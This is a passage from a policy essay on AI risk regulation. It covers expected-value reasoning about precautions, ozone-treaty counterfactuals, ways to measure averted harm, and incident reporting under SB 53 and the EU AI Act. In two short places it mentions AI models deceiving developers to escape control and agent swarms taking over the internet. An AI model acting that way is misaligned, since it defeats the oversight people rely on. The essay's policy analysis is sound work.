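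*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) argues that Pinker has made the same sort of error. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would still make GPT-3's elementary mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

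But all of these forecasts are about capability or sales, not harm. Pinker could be wrong about what AI can do and still be right that it won't kill everyone. In 2019, OpenAI's staff were right about where language models were heading but couldn't show how much damage would follow. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which AI is moving from claims about speed and scale. Predictions of harm also need to be separated from predictions of capability, because even a very capable system does damage only if someone misuses it or loses control of it, and the defences then fail.

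The link between the two kinds of forecast is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a sceptic in early 2025 gave a dangerous capability a 30% chance of arriving by 2027, and thought that if it did arrive, serious harm would follow 10% of the time. The chance of harm was then

0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

If progress since then has persuaded the sceptic that the capability is 90% likely to arrive, the estimate becomes

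0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

Todd's results give this person good reason to triple the estimate, but no reason to change the 10%. Someone like Sharp, whose doubts are mostly about that second number, can accept all of Todd's findings and remain fairly calm. Evidence about the second number has to come from attacks, accidents and the performance of defences, and so far it is much less dramatic than the evidence about capability. In the first half of 2026, attackers used flaws found with AI no more often than other flaws.

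Forecasts that fall due in 2027 will test claims about capability and claims about harm separately. According to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI laboratory to arrive that year, which is a claim about capability. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet also involves a capability, but he estimated that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His window of 6 to 12 months ends in September 2027. If such a swarm becomes possible and no such damage occurs, critics will count his warning as another false alarm, but they will be right only if nobody did anything in the meantime that prevented the damage.

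## How regulators can justify preparation that leaves no visible harm

A regulator has to decide on an AI safeguard before anyone can settle arguments like the one over Amodei's warning. If nothing goes wrong afterwards, many people will call the safeguard needless. The regulator can foresee that loss of credibility and count it among the drawbacks of preparing, along with the expense.

### A price for lost credibility

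Let p be the chance that serious harm will occur if nobody acts, and e the chance that the precaution will prevent it. L is the loss if the harm occurs and C is the price of the precaution. K is the credibility cost, meaning the value of later warnings and precautions that people will reject because this one looked needless. Preparation is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C + (1 − p(1 − e)) × K

The left side is the expected loss averted. On the right, K is multiplied by the chance that no harm appears, because harm appears only if the threat is real and the precaution fails.

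Suppose a threat has a 3% chance of causing a loss of $1,000 million, and a precaution costing $10 million would stop it 80% of the time. In millions of dollars:

expected benefit: 0.03 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 24

chance of no visible harm: 1 − 0.03 × 0.2 = 99.4%

highest K at which preparing still pays: (24 − 10) / 0.994 ≈ 14

Of 1,000 such precautions, 970 would be false alarms, 24 would avert the harm and 6 would fail. The public would see no harm in 994 cases and could not identify the 24 successes among them, so the regulator would lose K in credibility in all 994. It would avoid that loss only in the 6 cases where the precaution failed and everyone could see that the danger was real.

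Explaining the successes better would help little in this example. Even if everybody recognised all 24, the regulator would still lose K on each of the 970 false alarms, and the highest acceptable K would rise only from 14.1 to 14.4. With an unlikely threat, the regulator gains more by making false alarms less damaging and by stating the probability beforehand, so that people expect most of them. With a threat that has a 50% chance of being real, 40 of the 90 quiet outcomes in every 100 cases would be successes, so proving success would help much more.

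K is hard to measure, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose a quiet outcome now makes people 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the next precaution. If that precaution has the same net value as this one, 14, then K is only 1.4. But if it guards against a much larger danger and has a net value of 1,000, a fall of two percentage points makes K 20. That is more than the 14 gained from today's precaution, so today's precaution is no longer justified. People who fear an AI catastrophe therefore have especially strong reason to avoid needless alarms about lesser dangers.

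A regulator also loses credibility by ignoring a threat that turns out to be real. The formula leaves out this loss, but the regulator can account for it by adding it to L.

### How people can abuse the estimates

If K is zero, the precaution in the example breaks even when p is 1.25%. A supporter who estimates p at 3% and an opponent who estimates it at 1% will reach opposite conclusions, and with a new technology neither can prove the other wrong. Supporters can also inflate L. A loss of $10 trillion would justify the same $10 million precaution even if p were one in 800,000.

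In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole method. They argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. No one can be sure that a restriction reduces the danger either, since it may also keep tools from defenders. They add that some costs cannot be measured, such as the harm to democratic legitimacy when a state limits people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

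This is a strong objection to any rule that rests on one guessed probability. It is weaker if the regulator calculates and publishes the break-even probability, 1.25%, and asks whether the evidence supports a higher one. People can agree that a danger is more likely than that without agreeing on how much more likely.

A regulator can also check whether a decision still makes sense under different guesses. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, which tests a plan against hundreds of plausible futures instead of a single forecast. In the small version below, the threat would again cause a loss of 1,000, and the figures are net gains before subtracting any loss of credibility.

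| Chance of harm | Full precaution (costs 10, 80% effective) | Cheaper precaution (costs 2, 40% effective) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −6 | 0 |
| 1% | −2 | 2 |
| 3% | 14 | 10 |
| 10% | 70 | 38 |

The cheaper precaution never loses money in this range, but it forgoes large benefits if the danger is likely. A regulator who cannot narrow the range could start with the cheaper precaution and plan how to expand it.

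### The world without the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol left no comparison group, so scientists have had to simulate what would have happened without it. They call this scenario the "world avoided".

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) modelled an atmosphere in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065.

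Nobody can check a simulation of 2065 against measurements, so Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) studied past years in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*. They ran one model twice with the real weather of 1979 to 2013. One run used measured concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals, while the other assumed that production of them grew by 3% a year after 1987. The first run closely matched satellite measurements of ozone, which is a good reason to trust the second, since only the chemicals differed.

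In the spring of 2011, ozone over the Arctic fell to about 230 Dobson units, the standard measure, which is just above the 220 that scientists use to define a hole. The model run with the treaty reproduced this. In the run without it, ozone fell below 120 units, and the Arctic had a hole about as large as the Antarctic holes of the 1990s. The Antarctic hole in that run was 40% larger by 2013 than the real one.

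*Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* (Bernhard, Bais and colleagues, 2023) describes another check, which compared ultraviolet radiation measured at 17 ground sites with simulations of the world with and without the Montreal Protocol. The measurements fitted the simulations with the treaty. Without it, spring radiation at the South Pole would have more than doubled between 1996 and 2020, but measured radiation fell by 10%, with an uncertainty of 34 percentage points either way. At Thessaloniki in Greece, spring radiation rose by 16%, mostly because the city had cleaned up its air, so a regulator who looked only at the outcome there would have wrongly blamed the treaty.

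The size of the averted harm depends on the hypothetical world used for comparison. *Estimation of skin and ocular damage avoided in the United States* estimates that the treaty in its present form prevents 443 million skin cancers among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, compared with no controls. According to UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, the original 1987 treaty would have prevented 223 million, so about half of the benefit comes from later amendments. Chipperfield and colleagues think it unlikely that production would have kept growing until the middle of this century while evidence of damage mounted. Governments would probably have acted eventually, though late, so the estimates for 2065 exaggerate what the treaty achieved much more than the estimate for 2011 does.

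Weather can hide the effect of the treaty in any one year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. When NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reported this bad result, it also estimated the treaty's effect. The hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. Other regulators could also report estimates of the harm their precautions prevented, especially in bad years.

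The ozone scientists had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that by the mid-1980s the damage had proved far worse than forecast. Researchers could study an existing hole and work out its chemistry. That chemistry also stayed the same once chlorine emissions were regulated, whereas attackers adapt to new defences.

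The scientists also kept measuring the ozone layer, and every four years a panel assesses it for the treaty's members. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) credits continuous monitoring with a key role in evaluating the treaty and supporting its amendment. The next full assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (NOAA, 2026). Monitoring can also expose cheating. After 2012 the concentration of one banned chemical began to fall more slowly than expected, and scientists traced part of the slowdown to new emissions in eastern China, which now appear to have stopped. Yet *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery. If governments stop funding the instruments because the problem seems solved, they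 will lose the evidence that their precautions worked.

### What an AI regulator could measure

Several kinds of evidence could do for AI what the satellites and the two model runs did for ozone.

| Method | What to record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Dangerous tasks a model completes with the safeguard on and off | Whether anyone would attempt them |
| Blocked attempts | A random sample of blocked requests, sorted by apparent intent | Whether the users went elsewhere |
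| Near misses | Attacks and leaks that got past one defence before another stopped them | How many nobody noticed |
| Comparison groups | Fraud among users who get a scam filter early and those who get it a month later | The effect on rare catastrophes |
| Modelling | Expected attacks with and without the safeguard | Any step for which there are no data |

Here is how a regulator could combine them. Suppose a company's filter blocks 10,000 requests for help with cyberattacks in a year. Auditors read a random 500 and find 5 from people who clearly meant to attack someone. Controlled tests show that the unprotected model would have raised such a person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Then

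serious attempts: 10,000 × 5/500 = 100

attacks prevented: 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 2

If half of these people could have got equally good help from another company's model, the filter prevented only one attack. That estimate is also imprecise because the sample is small. Finding 5 in 500 is consistent with about 30 to 230 serious attempts, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 attacks prevented.

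One attack prevented sounds much less impressive than 10,000 blocked requests, but it is an estimate of harm. Like the Arctic calculation, it comes from examining one situation twice with a single input changed, and the result depends on the comparison chosen. Removing one company's filter might make little difference, while removing every company's might make a great deal, so a regulator should publish both estimates.

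Serious attempts to make biological weapons are probably too rare for this sort of sampling. Tests can show whether the model would help someone make one, and investigators may occasionally identify a real plotter, but an honest regulator would usually have to report that nobody knows how much harm the safeguard averted.

Little of the necessary information exists. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people use AI, and note that the best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it contains only what journalists chose to cover. They suggest judging every AI policy partly by how much evidence it would produce. This is excellent advice for anticipatory safeguards, because if a safeguard produces no evidence, its supporters have no way to justify it after a year without visible harm.

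### Precautions that cost less when they prove unnecessary

A regulator can say at the start what evidence would lead it to end a precaution. For example, it could promise to drop a biology filter if two independent trials found that the model without the filter gave novices no real help. Critics could then win the argument by producing that evidence, and the regulator could not keep changing its reason for the rule.

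Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans in advance, stating which findings would make them act and what they would do. Companies could post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act. Mengesha wants the registry mainly to improve coordination in a crisis, but also warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Each party could also state in its filing when it would end its measures. Mengesha would allow the authority to keep the filings themselves confidential. That makes sense for security details, but the conditions for ending a measure can reassure the public only if they are published.

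The regulator can also decide separately whether to build a safeguard and whether to use it, as American officials failed to do with the vaccine in 1976. If the earlier precaution that costs 10 takes 4 to build and 6 to run, the regulator can build it now and run it only if a capability evaluation finds the danger. In this example, the evaluation detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger.

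chance of running the safeguard: 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 12.4%

expected cost: 4 + 0.124 × 6 ≈ 4.7

expected benefit: 0.9 × 24 = 21.6

The net gain rises from 14 to about 17, even though the evaluation misses a tenth of the real dangers. Users would face a needless restriction in about 10% of cases instead of 97%, so the safeguard should lose much less credibility. These benefits depend on completing the evaluation before the danger appears and on the safeguard working when someone switches it on.

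Break clauses and reserved capacity do the same for government purchases. A government could pay testing laboratories a retainer for staff and computing available within days, and buy the full amount only when an evaluation justifies it. It should hold occasional drills to check whether the capacity exists, which France did not do with its mask makers.

The ozone treaty suggests that letting members withdraw does not weaken a commitment, at least when the treaty works, although governments sometimes fear it will. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that members may withdraw after four years, but none ever has.

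An expiry date makes legislators review a rule, but it can also end a good rule through neglect or political bargaining. Legislators should base renewal on test results and the kind of estimate worked out above. They should not let a rule lapse simply because nothing bad has happened, since the rule may be the reason.

Some measures that are too expensive to justify against one threat are worth having if they protect against several. Suppose an emergency team costs 10 and would halve the damage from three unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected benefit is 5 against one threat, which is less than the team costs, but 15 against all three. Such a team also responds to small emergencies, so taxpayers see it at work.

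In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a similar case for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from damage. Jackson imagines four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse reduce them to different degrees. Resilience mostly protects profits in the milder futures, but in the worse ones it may decide whether a firm or even a country survives. A country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still end up better off than its rivals if it suffers fewer accidents. The argument assumes that damaging AI incidents will be common. If they are rare, resilience will look as wasteful as any other unused precaution.

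### Official sceptics and compulsory evaluation

These designs need somebody willing to argue that a precaution is unnecessary. Quiggin thinks nobody had a reason to do so before 2000, and proposes making scepticism an official job wherever there is strong pressure to agree. His model is the Devil's Advocate, the Catholic Church official who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. Quiggin infers from this that the office had been a real obstacle, though the pope may have abolished it because he already wanted more saints.

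An official sceptic on AI would need access to unpublished test results and the right to publish a dissent before a rule takes effect. The sceptic should also challenge decisions to do nothing, or the office will just lobby against safeguards. Officials may still learn to ignore a colleague whose job is to disagree with them. Requiring the regulator to answer each objection in writing could help, because later evaluators could then check who was right.

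Quiggin thinks such evaluation is especially necessary for preventive programmes. It would have to be compulsory, since nobody chose to evaluate the Y2K repairs properly, and start before the programme does. An evaluator who arrives two years later can't reconstruct which firms had repaired their computers or what a filter blocked in its first month. A law could set aside a small share of each programme's budget for evaluation and give the work to a body that had no part in the decision.

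Quiggin doubts that his reforms would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but he thinks they might have reduced the total and moved some of the money into general disaster preparation. He also objects to the reliance on lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits gives AI companies the same reason to overspend wherever a court can hold them liable for a missing safeguard.

### The evidence dilemma in AI rules

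The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late for any measure to work. The report says governments can ease the dilemma by tying specific protections to new evidence of risk, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first approach minimizes needless restrictions but depends on early warning. The second protects better when warning is short but blocks more harmless models, because their developers may be unable to prove they are safe.

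The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom asked a group of experts to write when he vetoed SB 1047, appeared in June 2025. It argued that governments need not wait for observable harm, because modelling, experiments and the history of other industries are also evidence. Its analogy was that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict great damage. The principle is right, but harm from an AI model is harder to predict than an explosion, which physicists can calculate, because it depends largely on what people try to do with the model. The report's proposals address this difficulty better than its analogy does. They include independent testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

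SB 53, the California law that followed, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, and another department must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, which is a modest but useful protection against an outdated rule.

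The law's definition of an incident will limit what readers can learn from the summaries. Three of its four categories require harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards work, most years will produce few reports or none, and readers will be unable to tell whether the safeguards prevented harm or there was no danger.

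European rules have much the same weakness. The AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents, which it defines by their results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code comes closer to covering near misses because it includes serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model, even if no one has used the stolen model to do damage.

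Both systems would show much more if companies also had to report near misses and audited samples of blocked requests. Companies will resist this if every report could lead to a fine or bad press. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots report their own near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. An AI regulator could likewise let a separate body collect the reports and publish only the totals.

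The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire could check those totals. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check.

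Auditors could supply several figures that companies have not disclosed, such as how often a classifier blocks a harmless question. But they will depend on those companies for their fees and, like the managers who dealt with Y2K, will have more to fear from missing a danger than from recommending a useless control. The standards should therefore require auditors to report each safeguard's burden as well as its gaps, and to name any safeguards they would remove.

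### Rules that outlive their reasons

Critics of anticipatory rules object that these remedies work less well in practice than they seem to, because a rule tends to create groups that depend on it. Auditors, compliance departments and the regulator's own staff all have reasons to defend it, and large companies may find that it keeps out smaller rivals. Y2K is a partial counterexample. According to Quiggin, governments had expected their programmes to run for years but closed them within months. But the date change gave everyone an obvious time to stop, which AI will not provide.

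Narayanan and Kapoor add that a rule can lock in categories too early. A law that labels all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that refuses claims. A law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and all others may discourage companies from trying new forms of human oversight. They stress that they are arguing for flexible regulation, not against regulation. An expiry date would not help much in such cases, because companies may have built their products around the categories before the law expires.

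They propose resilience instead. They agree with the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that it is too hard to identify AI's risks before people use it, so governments should concentrate on limiting the damage when something goes wrong. They list "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens to AI, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and encouragement for software developers to use AI defensively. They oppose most attempts to restrict who can have powerful models, arguing that such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone exposed if one company's model leaks or one widely used model has a flaw. Restrictions on the materials and equipment for making biological weapons work whether or not a terrorist uses AI.

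Resilience also has political advantages. It often leaves the hazard visible, as a seawall does. It restricts people less than a licence or a ban, and they are likely to forgive an unnecessary backup system sooner than an unnecessary prohibition. The case for resilience is persuasive for dangers that are frequent and limited, such as fraud and most cyberattacks.

The case for relying on resilience instead of prevention is weaker when nobody can undo the harm. Mengesha wants much more investment in resilience but accepts that prevention still comes first for risks to human survival. In *Cyber attacks?*, Blanchette and Vaast (2026) want AI developers to search for unlikely but severe failures in advance instead of patching each one after it happens. This will produce many false alarms, because people can imagine far more disasters than will ever occur, so a regulator would still need to check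 whether p × e × L justifies the cost of preparing for each one.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a conflict between the two approaches. They would cautiously promote competition and the open release of models so that defenders everywhere can use them, but they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what the two expect. A government can revise or end a testing programme or a reporting rule, but it cannot recall a model that has been openly released. A short delay to test a model for an uncertain but possibly catastrophic capability is therefore easier to justify than a permanent restriction on all such models.
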